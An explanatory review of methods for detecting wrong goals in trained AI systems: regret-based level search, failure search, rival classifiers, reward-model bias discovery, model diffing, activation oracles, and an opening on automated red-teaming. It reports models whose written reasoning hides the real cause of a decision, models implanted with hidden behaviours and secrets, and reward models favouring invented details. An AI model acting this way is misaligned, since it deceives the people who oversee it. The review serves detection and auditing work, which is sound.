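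The guarantee is also weaker if the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors. A mouse will sometimes pick the wrong door and have positive regret, whatever its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust their bound for this unavoidable regret, and a tester would also have to account for it before treating high regret as a sign of a wrong goal.

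### Three mazes and three ways of choosing levels

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the usual training level has the cheese in the top left corner, and a distinguishing level puts it anywhere in the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and dish usually occupy the same square, and a distinguishing level places them independently. The researchers represented the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese once, to make the agent more likely to pursue the dish. Keys and Chests is their version of the game in which an agent can learn to value keys too much. Its training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

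They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization draws each new batch of levels from the fixed mixture. This is ordinary training.
- Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. Some of the time it draws new levels from the mixture and estimates the agent's regret on them, and the rest of the time it trains the agent on levels from the buffer. The levels with the highest estimated regret stay.
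- ACCEL does the same but also edits the levels it has just used for training. It makes twelve small random changes to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the results with high regret.

The last two need a value for regret, which depends on the best possible return. The "max-latest" estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved on that level during training and subtracts its current average return. The "oracle-latest" estimator replaces that highest return with the exact best return, which a separate program computes by solving the maze.

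With domain randomization, agents kept pursuing the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to stop them. These thresholds suggest that the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the exact best return, worked in all three games at every proportion of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The methods worked as expected, in that the buffer usually contained a much larger proportion of distinguishing levels than the mixture it drew from.

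Longer training helped domain randomization but did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 1 in 1,000 when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The researchers also tested agents trained in Cheese in the Corner, each on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents went for the cheese in most positions but had "blind spots" where they failed. A tester who tried only two or three positions could easily miss these.

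### Using the adversary as a detector

Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed their method to train better agents, but the part that chooses levels doesn't change the agent. It runs the current policy, ranks levels by regret and saves those with the highest regret in a buffer. If a tester freezes the policy and keeps running that part, the buffer becomes a list of levels on which the policy does badly.

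*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies this kind of search to a trained policy. Its method, MADRID, searches for varied levels where the policy has high regret. Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy, which is usually unavailable, so MADRID compares the target with a set of other policies, none of which has to be optimal. If one of them does better than the target on a level, the difference is a lower bound on the target's regret there.

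This kind of comparison matters more when the policy is frozen. A mouse that always goes to the corner may never have reached the cheese in a given maze. Its best return and its current average there are then both 0, so the max-latest estimator gives a regret of 0, although the true regret is 0.91. During training, random exploration or an earlier version of the agent may have found the cheese and set a higher best return. A tester with a frozen policy needs an example of success from elsewhere, such as a reference policy that does go to the cheese. If all the reference policies were trained on the same levels, they may all go to the corner too, and comparing them won't reveal the failure.

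Detection is easier than training in one respect, since a single clear failure is enough. If 1% of a generator's levels are distinguishing, 300 random levels will usually include one, and a program that computes regret can identify it without a clever search. If only 1 in 100,000 are, the tester would need about 300,000 levels for the same odds. Prioritized replay wouldn't find the first one sooner, because it only replays levels the generator has already produced.

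High regret also does not show why the policy failed. A mouse that gets stuck in a dead end can have the same regret as one that runs straight to the corner. To confirm that their agents had learned the wrong goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often the mouse reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing levels. They could do that because they had designed each game around a known proxy. A tester without a candidate proxy would have to watch what the policy does in the levels the search returns.

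### When nobody knows the best possible score

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization, and its buffer contained no more distinguishing levels than the original mixture. The same method succeeded when it used the exact best return, so the estimate caused the failure.

The distinguishing levels in this game have only three chests, and an agent that goes after keys is unlikely to open all three quickly by chance. Its best recorded return is therefore well below the maximum possible, so the estimator understated its regret in these levels. In a level with ten chests, lucky runs are more common and the best recorded return is closer to the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom became a disadvantage here, because the method followed the misleading estimates further than prioritized replay did.

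Computing the exact value required knowledge of the game. For the two cheese games, a program finds the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects in each level and takes the best. This is feasible in a small grid, but *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, and that practical methods use heuristic substitutes.

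For tasks that end in success or failure, one substitute is "learnability", which favours levels that an agent solves some of the time. This suits training because occasional success proves that the level is solvable and gives the agent something to learn from. But learnability is less likely to expose an agent that pursues its proxy consistently. A mouse that always ignores the cheese and goes to the corner never solves the levels that distinguish the two goals, so learnability gives them the same low priority as impossible levels.

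### What people put into the search

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they assume no knowledge of the proxy or of which levels are distinguishing. They do assume that training can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there. Whoever builds the environment therefore does part of the tester's work by making sure both assumptions hold.

Their experiments with ACCEL's edits illustrate the first assumption. In the main version, the edits could move walls and the mouse's starting square but not the cheese. Once this version had a few distinguishing levels, it could make more by altering copies of them, but it could not create the first one, so it failed when the training mixture contained none. Only one of the four versions they tried succeeded without any distinguishing levels in the mixture, and it could create them itself. In Cheese in the Corner, its edits included moving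 the cheese to a random square.

Langosco and colleagues made the same edit by hand when they moved the coin, and here too someone had to choose which feature to vary. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes this step, in which someone expresses the environment as parameters for the program to adapt, as the key to all automatic environment design. A search cannot vary a feature that has no parameter, just as a tester cannot identify a feature missing from their list, however many levels they use.

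Modest variation in the right parameter can be more useful to a tester than wide variation in irrelevant ones. In another experiment, the researchers restricted distinguishing levels to ones with the cheese in a small region around the corner, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods made more use of the few levels with displaced cheese, and in some cases the resulting agents found cheese across the whole maze.

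The reward is harder to specify in unusual cases. Langosco and colleagues placed a red line and a yellow gem in a maze, and a regret search there would need a reward value for each object before it could start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there.

### Searching for rare failures in a trained policy

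Researchers were looking for failures in trained agents before anyone applied regret to goal misgeneralization. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tried to find catastrophic failures that random testing would miss. They used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing. After training for 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000. A tester could therefore run as many episodes as were used in training and still have a real chance of seeing no failure.

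Nearly every episode ends in the same result, which gives a search little information to guide it. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about pass/fail tests, which don't show how close a passing run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues solved the problem by learning from weaker agents. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, and the training logs recorded where each episode began and how it ended. The researchers trained a neural network on those records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To test the final agent, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

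The search took a median of 5 episodes to find a failure for the car and 33 for the humanoid, compared with about 1,000 and 110,000 for random testing. By their calculation, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. It cut the expected time for the humanoid from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A search that concentrates on difficult cases would normally exaggerate how often an agent fails. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving each failure a weight equal to how often its starting conditions occur naturally divided by how often the search selects them. About 750 episodes were then enough to estimate the car's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 11,000.

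This method would not have found the CoinRun proxy. The researchers deliberately searched only within the agent's training distribution, and in CoinRun every level there has the coin at the end. Widening the search wouldn't be enough, because the predictor learns from failures during training. No early CoinRun agent had run past a displaced coin, so the training records would contain no sign that coin position mattered. The researchers say the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents.

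A newer family of methods searches for variety as well as failure. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, apply this to robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Their method, Q-DEG, describes a simulated scene with 25 numbers, which set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, the camera's angle, and some colours. An evolutionary algorithm proposes scenes in batches of eight, and the robot attempts its task four times in each scene.

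Q-DEG is a white-box method because it sorts the scenes into a 100 by 100 grid using the policy's internal activations at the start of each attempt. A scene scores higher if the policy often fails in it or if its cell has few earlier failures. This keeps the search moving towards scenes that the policy represents differently, and testers don't have to decide in advance which kinds of failure count as different. Zhao and colleagues then train the policy on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes, and report that this improves robustness more than training on scenes from random variation or from a search for failure alone.

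People still choose the 25 numbers, define success, and write the constraints that keep the instruction meaningful. If the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a proposed scene separates the two, a program moves them back together with the smallest possible change. Without this repair, the "failures" would include scenes with no bowl next to the plate. But such constraints can also remove tests that would distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. If a robot had learned to reach for whatever is next to the plate, a tester would want some scenes in which the bowl and the plate are apart, with an instruction that fits those scenes.

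Q-DEG also counts the failure rate as zero if all four attempts fail, since it can't use such scenes for training and they might be impossible. A robot that reliably reached for the wrong object would fail all four times, so the search would treat the scene as if the robot had never failed. A tester who wanted to find wrong goals would have to remove this rule and exclude impossible scenes another way, for example by keeping only scenes where a person or a different policy can succeed.

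### Letting models build the environments

Learned models could extend a search beyond the environments people have programmed. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a Google DeepMind report, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used a video model as the test environment for two-armed robots. They trained Veo 2, which generates video from text, on recordings of robots to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy receives the predicted images as if they came from real cameras, and its response determines the next ones.

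To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers had an image-editing model make changes they described in words. They tried four kinds of change: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and a new object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most, followed by background changes and then the toys. Predicted and actual success rates correlated at 0.86, although the predicted rates were too low overall.

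One result looks a lot like goal misgeneralization. The researchers told the robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, and it went for a banana, which it knew from training. Videos of the new-object scenes showed that in a significant portion of the failures, the robot steered towards a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction. Nobody had to guess this pattern beforehand, but people did choose to introduce new objects, score the videos and notice the pattern. It also isn't certain that the robot had a wrong goal, because it may have lacked the ability to connect the words "pink brush" to the object.

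In a second experiment, on safety, Choromanski and colleagues relied more on models. They generated scenes together with instructions, and a language model discarded any that did not meet a list of requirements, such as containing a hazard and an ambiguity that the robot could resolve only by looking. In one scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the robot touched a human hand near the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. Both failures recurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. A person did not have to think of the specific scenes but did have to supply the list of requirements, which determined what kinds of problems the test could find.

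The test space of a video model is much larger than a space of 25 parameters, but its limits are harder to state. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the training data inherently limit such models, so rare or safety-critical situations, the ones a tester most wants to reach, are particularly challenging. In the Google DeepMind simulator, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) found that when the instructions don't match the scene, video models may invent the missing object or alter the scene so that the task appears to succeed. Such an error could hide a wrong goal, for instance if the robot reached for a banana and a brush then appeared in its gripper.

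Search makes such errors more of a problem. A program that keeps the worst results out of thousands will keep real failures of the policy, but also failures that occur only because the simulator is wrong. Even a simulator that is accurate on average can therefore produce a misleading list. Repeating the worst cases on a real robot, as Choromanski and colleagues did for some of their scenes, is a good check on false alarms, but it doesn't help with real failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce, because those never make the list.

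*StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards failures that someone has described in text. This can reveal dangers that ordinary generation would miss, but the tester has to name the failure first, which still requires some of the guesswork that searching by regret avoids.

For agents that work with text and software tools, a language model can simulate the environment. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses one prompt to have a model respond as the user or the tool would, with an example conversation to follow. It uses another to get a reward based on whether the agent understood the task, followed the rules and handled the tools' responses correctly. This could automate the judgement of failure, which regret search assumes is already available. But the rules still come from the task description, so if it doesn't cover an unusual case, the reward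 will depend on the model's guess about what the designers wanted.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that agents trained in hallucinated environments optimize against corrupted reward signals. The benchmark measures how reliably a model reproduces specified environment behaviour, and environments with implicit rules need separate validation. A test that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy often depends on an implicit rule. Before anyone moved the coin in CoinRun, it was always at the end of the level, though no one had written that down as a rule. A language model imitating examples of the game would probably have put the coin there too.

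## Generating candidate proxies by machine

Searching by regret finds environments where a policy does badly, but someone still has to work out what the policy was pursuing there. That requires a list of candidate proxies, and so far people have drawn up these lists by guessing. Researchers have also tried to get candidates from alternative models trained on the same data, from language models prompted to list what might matter, and from the internals of the network under test.

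### Training rival models to disagree

D'Amour and colleagues showed that comparing models trained from different random seeds can reveal inputs for which the training data don't settle the model's behavior, but this comparison can't expose a proxy that every model has learned. One way around this is to train the models to differ from one another, as *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does for classifiers. In the paper's running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background would both label these photographs perfectly.

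Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. It uses labelled source data, such as the photographs above, and unlabelled target data from the conditions that the classifier will meet later. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i E_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I_{ij}+\lambda_2\sum_i B_i.$$

Here $E_i$ measures how badly head $i$ labels the source data. The second term, $I_{ij}$, is the mutual information between the predictions of heads $i$ and $j$ on the target data, or how much one prediction reveals about the other. The penalty $B_i$ discourages a head from giving almost every target image the same label, and the $\lambda$s weight the last two terms.

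Simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features, because one head could give the opposite of another's answer on every target image while relying on the same feature. Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background agree on half of these images, and neither head's prediction helps to guess the other's. Their mutual information is therefore zero, whereas it is at its maximum for a head and its exact opposite.

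DivDis then ranks the target images by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and the method keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, and on one task a single label was enough. A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at a map of which parts of an image each head relies on.

In one experiment, the researchers used photographs of waterbirds and land birds and removed all the labelled examples in which the background didn't match the bird. They scored each method on the group of test images it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%. Two independently trained networks scored 34.8%, and choosing between them with extra labels raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

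This would not have worked if the target photographs had also shown only matching birds and backgrounds. Two heads that labelled the source data correctly would then have agreed on the target data too. Training could have reduced their mutual information only by making one of them wrong about images like those it had to get right, so it would not have pushed one head towards the bird and the other towards the background. The method needs some target images, which can be unlabelled, in which the bird and background don't match.

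Such data sometimes exist without anyone designing them. Lee and colleagues mention a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. Hospitals already take X-rays of untreated patients, which would separate the drain from the disease. The researchers also tested DivDis on tumour images, using 600,030 unlabelled images from a hospital that was missing from the labelled data. The method didn't require anyone to know how the hospitals' images differed. It reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods that used the unlabelled images.

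The heads show a tester which rules the training data allow, and a particular deployed model might follow any of them. The tester would have to run that model on the images where the heads disagree and see which head it matches. A person would then have to look at the images to describe what the matching head does, because the head doesn't come with a description of its rule. Two heads can represent only two rules, so a third feature that also predicts the label may never show up.

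### Rival reward functions in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this idea to the coin game. They first trained a standard agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that ignored the coin and kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

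They then used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It started with images from the training levels and information about which situations had earned a reward. An agent then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each without receiving any information about reward. ACE compared the two sets of images and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.

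A person could choose between the two functions by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. After this single choice, the agent trained for 100,000 time steps on levels with displaced coins, using the chosen function as its reward, and then collected 71.70% of the coins. A version that skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two functions collected 65.42%.

The improvement may partly reflect practice rather than better goals, because the ACE agents, unlike the standard agent, had practised on levels with displaced coins. But the change in goal was visible in individual levels. In one, the standard agent left the coin behind and jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. It is harder to judge whether the method would work as well elsewhere, because ACE is proprietary and Armstrong and colleagues do not explain how it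 derives its two hypotheses.

The researchers did not give ACE "go right" as a candidate proxy, but they did give it levels in which the coin had already moved. Without those levels, ACE could not have told the two reward functions apart, so someone still had to think of varying the coin's position. ACE added a way to identify the proxy without reward information from the new levels.

### Language models that propose what to vary

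A language model can suggest an attribute that might matter and write examples that isolate it. Testers then don't have to find data in which the attribute already varies.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) generated candidate proxies by machine for reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. If the answers people preferred tended to share some irrelevant attribute, the reward model may have learned to reward that attribute. The researchers examined Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on a standard ranking of reward models.

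The researchers began with 20 handwritten topics, such as requests to debug Python or affirm a conspiracy theory. Language models turned each topic into many user prompts and answered them, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model read the answers with their scores and proposed attributes that seemed more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions didn't mention reward-model biases, because the researchers didn't want it to repeat biases it had learned about in training.

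To test an attribute $A$, a rewriting model made two versions of each answer, one with the attribute and one without, and changed as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's preference is the average difference in score:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[R(x,y^{i}_{A=1})-R(x,y^{i}_{A=0})\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $i$ numbers the pairs of answers to it. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same pairs, and $J(A)$ is the share in which it preferred the version with the attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$, meaning that the reward model likes it and the judge does not. The program kept the most promising attributes, had a language model propose variations on them, and repeated the process. At the end, the surviving attributes had to pass a test with rewriters from three companies, and a person removed duplicates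 and attributes that weren't really undesirable.

This produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a fresh test set, 10 of them showed a statistically significant effect for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven failed this test after passing every earlier check, though some may be real, since the threshold was strict. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught. When users asked about made-up events, it favoured answers containing an uncited quotation from a named official.

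The reward model also gave answers to political questions higher scores when they had three spaces between words, which hardly any tester would have guessed. The search found this partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the proposer suggested typographical errors as an attribute. Typos lowered the reward model's score, but the judge disliked them so strongly that the search kept the attribute. The next variation, repeated words, did no better. The search then tried extra spaces, which raised the score by 0.91, and finally triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 and which the judge preferred in only 3% of pairs. This repeated search did better than making the same number of proposals all at once, but the researchers ran each version only once.

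A person wrote the 20 topics, and that choice limited what the search could find. Across a broad mixture of prompts, formatting an answer as a list changed its score by only 0.02 on average, but for requests for how-to guides, the change was 2.30. A tester who used only the broad mixture would have concluded that lists had almost no effect on the reward model's scores.

Wang and colleagues also planted preferences for three known attributes, such as opening with "Sure", to see what the proposer would miss. It did best when many of the sampled answers had the attribute and many did not, although the rates are rough because each condition had only ten trials. So the proposer still partly depends on variation already in the sampled answers, even though the rewriters can create more. Surprisingly, it often suggested the right attribute even when noise nearly hid the effect on the scores, perhaps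 because it relied on a prior about which attributes matter.

A proposal can also be right but too narrow. After the search found the preference for uncited quotations, the researchers wrote and tested a broader attribute themselves, the presence of specific, believable false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52, but the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs. The preference for quotations was probably one case of this broader preference, which a person had to propose.

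A language model doesn't always learn the biases of the reward model used to train it. A reward model that favors triple spaces, for example, can't reinforce them if the language model never produces them during training. Biases found in a reward model are therefore candidate proxies for the language model, and still need to be tested there.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) also has a model propose explanations for a reward model's scores and keeps those that pass a counterfactual test. It identified six likely biases from 50 pairs of answers, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning the reward models on data designed to counter these biases made them more robust.

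### Biases that models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit the proxy a tester is looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one case and acceptable in the other, and did not cite religion in either. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

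Their method finds such influences without a list from the tester. A program sorts the inputs for a task, such as loan applications, into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but none of the decisions, and proposes concepts that might affect the decision. It also writes instructions for adding each concept to an input or removing it, and another model follows them to produce pairs of inputs.

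The statistical test uses only pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose adding a concept turns 60 rejections into acceptances and 20 acceptances into rejections. The concept probably matters, because if it had no effect, the changes should be split about equally between the two directions. The program drops a concept if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of these cases, because the aim is to find concepts missing from the model's stated reasoning. It tests the remaining concepts on more and more inputs and drops unpromising ones early.

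The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The method rediscovered biases that people had found by hand, including effects of gender and race, and also found some that nobody had looked for. QwQ-32B, for example, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description had no language requirement. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Most effects were a few percentage points.

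To measure the hit rate, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour or disfavour 20 concepts. The method detected 85% of these biases and always got the direction right. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly filtered out every case. All the misses came from the filter, which misclassified related words in the model's reasoning as an admission of bias. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how often the proposer would fail to suggest an obscure concept.

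False alarms are harder to count for natural biases, because nobody knows which biases the model really has. A language model that checked the edited pairs removed 42% of the proposed concepts because the edits also changed something else. The test is also strict and corrects for the number of concepts tried. Yet only 67% of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, so the weaker ones need confirmation. When the researchers repeated the loan experiment with five random seeds on one model, they found a gender bias every time and a bias towards proficient English four times. They never found contradictory biases.

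Unlike rival models, the proposer doesn't rely on existing variation. It might well suggest moving the coin even if it were given thirty CoinRun frames that all had the coin on the right. But the researchers acknowledge that their method can detect only the biases that the language model proposes. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they are likely to propose what people would. They are less likely to suggest "relies on the green channel of the screen image", which Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in the yellow gem maze. Someone also has to make the edited versions. That is easy for text, but in a game the level generator must have a parameter for the feature.

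### Comparing a model with its predecessor

With white-box methods, testers look for candidate proxies inside the network itself. They often have both a fine-tuned language model, which developers trained further on a smaller set of examples, and the version from before that training. In model diffing, testers look for systematic differences between the two.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they calculated the average difference in a middle layer:

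$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right),$$

where $h_j(x_n)$ is the activation at token $j$ of passage $x_n$ and the superscripts mark the fine-tuned and original models.

They turned these differences into words in two ways. First, they inserted the difference into the model's processing of a short prompt and looked at which words it then predicted. Second, they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered an unrelated question, a method called steering. One model had been trained only on number sequences that happened to give it a preference for cats. Its predicted words included "cat" and "kitty", and when steered, it put cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

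An agent based on GPT-5 read these results, formed hypotheses and tested them by sending up to five prompts to both versions. It had no hints about the subject of the fine-tuning. The researchers tried it on 33 models with implanted behaviours, including false beliefs about baking and a tendency to give risky financial advice. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of them, compared with 39% for a black-box agent that could send 50 prompts. Its descriptions earned one of the top two grades out of five for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the black-box agent. Without sending any prompts, the GPT-5 agent identified the broad purpose in 82% of the models.

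The method probably works so well because the fine-tuning examples all shared a theme. A model can do slightly better on such data by keeping the theme active even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed the difference from a model's activations, the model generally did worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. When they mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the traces faded. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above the level for naming the broad topic.

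### Proxies that develop throughout training

Comparing a model with a predecessor is most useful when the predecessor lacks the proxy but is otherwise similar. The CoinRun agent had no such predecessor. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level from the start of training, so the agent learned to run right while learning to recognize and jump over obstacles. The difference between the trained and untrained networks would include everything the agent had learned, not just the proxy. A copy saved late in training would have most of the same skills, but it would also run right already, so comparing it with the final version would not reveal the proxy.

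Minder and colleagues have some evidence of this difficulty in language models. They looked for traces of the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and found little or nothing. In another experiment, they compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before the chat training, and the agent did about as well as before. But the narrow fine-tuning had come last and accounted for most of the difference between the models. The result therefore shows that a large earlier change doesn't hide a narrow later one, but not that the agent could have identified a proxy that built up gradually throughout training. The 91% hit rate on implanted behaviours is probably much higher than the rate would be for natural proxies.

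Even among implanted behaviours, success depends on how developers trained them into the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the weights of the two versions and keeps only the largest direction of change in each weight matrix. On AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours, this greatly improved results for behaviours learned from synthetic documents, but did little better than the baseline for those learned from example transcripts. The paper's other method, which doesn't need an earlier version of the model, compares the model with a reference model instructed to behave safely and amplifies the differences in the words they predict. But the instructions partly determine which differences appear.

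A tester could also compare the model with an unrelated one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends comparisons of internal features to models with different designs, whereas earlier published work had focused on comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Such a comparison might help if the other model had learned the intended goal. If both had trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, they might well share the proxy, and the comparison would show nothing unusual.

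### When comparing answers is enough

Some model diffing uses only what the models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods on pairs of models that were given the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simple method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group. The more elaborate method passed the answers through a separate "reader" model and used a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's activations down into features that people can interpret. It then searched for features that were active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

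The two methods produced hypotheses that were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the simple method's descriptions were more general. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method found that one used tables to organize information, while the other method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up those tables. Both were correct, and a direct count showed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. But both methods worked only from the models' answers, since even the reader model processed nothing else. The result therefore doesn't show that a language model can replace access to the internals of the model under test.

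Comparing answers can miss an assumption that the prompts don't bring out. In one case, researchers had fine-tuned a model to assume that the user was female. Neither method found this assumption. The methods instead reported shorter answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers to these prompts and found that the assumption had never surfaced in them.

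### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle can find information that a model doesn't write down. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They collect an activation $v$ from the model under test and add it, rescaled, to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder in the question:

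$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The oracle learned from about a million examples, which consisted of questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the place the activations came from. None came from models with implanted behaviours.

The researchers tested the oracle on models that had learned to keep secrets. Some played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%. The oracle also did better than earlier white-box methods on models that assumed the user's gender. A black-box method beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

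These results depended on asking the right question. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and used the one that worked better on a separate set of examples. A tester who asks an oracle about the user's gender already has a candidate in mind. In another experiment, they gave the oracle the difference between the activations of an original model and a fine-tuned one. The oracle could often identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompt was innocuous. This method requires less guessing, but testers need a suitable earlier version of the model for comparison.

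It can also be hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that alone. A tester could learn just as much from such a case by reading the text. The guessing game is a better test than most because the secret word never appears in the text.

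Even an accurate reading of a network's internals gives only a hypothesis about what the network will do. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the end wall, but the agent went past it. Steering has a similar weakness, because a model that writes about cats when researchers amplify a direction in its activations may rarely mention them otherwise. To confirm a candidate proxy, the tester still needs a test in which the proxy and the intended goal would lead to different behavior.

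Testing a candidate proxy can be difficult even when the candidate is right. Suppose an oracle has correctly reported that a model assumes its users are women. The tester now needs prompts that the model would answer differently if it assumed the user was a man. Kempf and colleagues found that few of their 1,000 real prompts were suitable, and even on those the assumption appeared rarely and inconsistently.

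## Automated red-teaming of language models

Prompts that separate a candidate proxy from the intended goal can be rare in ordinary use, so a tester may have to search for them. Automated red-teaming uses one language model to write prompts, or whole conversations, intended to bring out unwanted behaviour in another model, the target. The term covers two kinds of search. In the first, the tester describes a behaviour and a program looks for inputs that produce it. In the second, the tester wants to find out whether the target does anything unwanted, including things nobody has described. A program can be excellent at the first kind and useless for the second. For example, a program told to look for invented facts may find a thousand prompts that produce them, but could still miss unwanted behaviour that nobody told it to look for.

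### Finding inputs for a described behaviour

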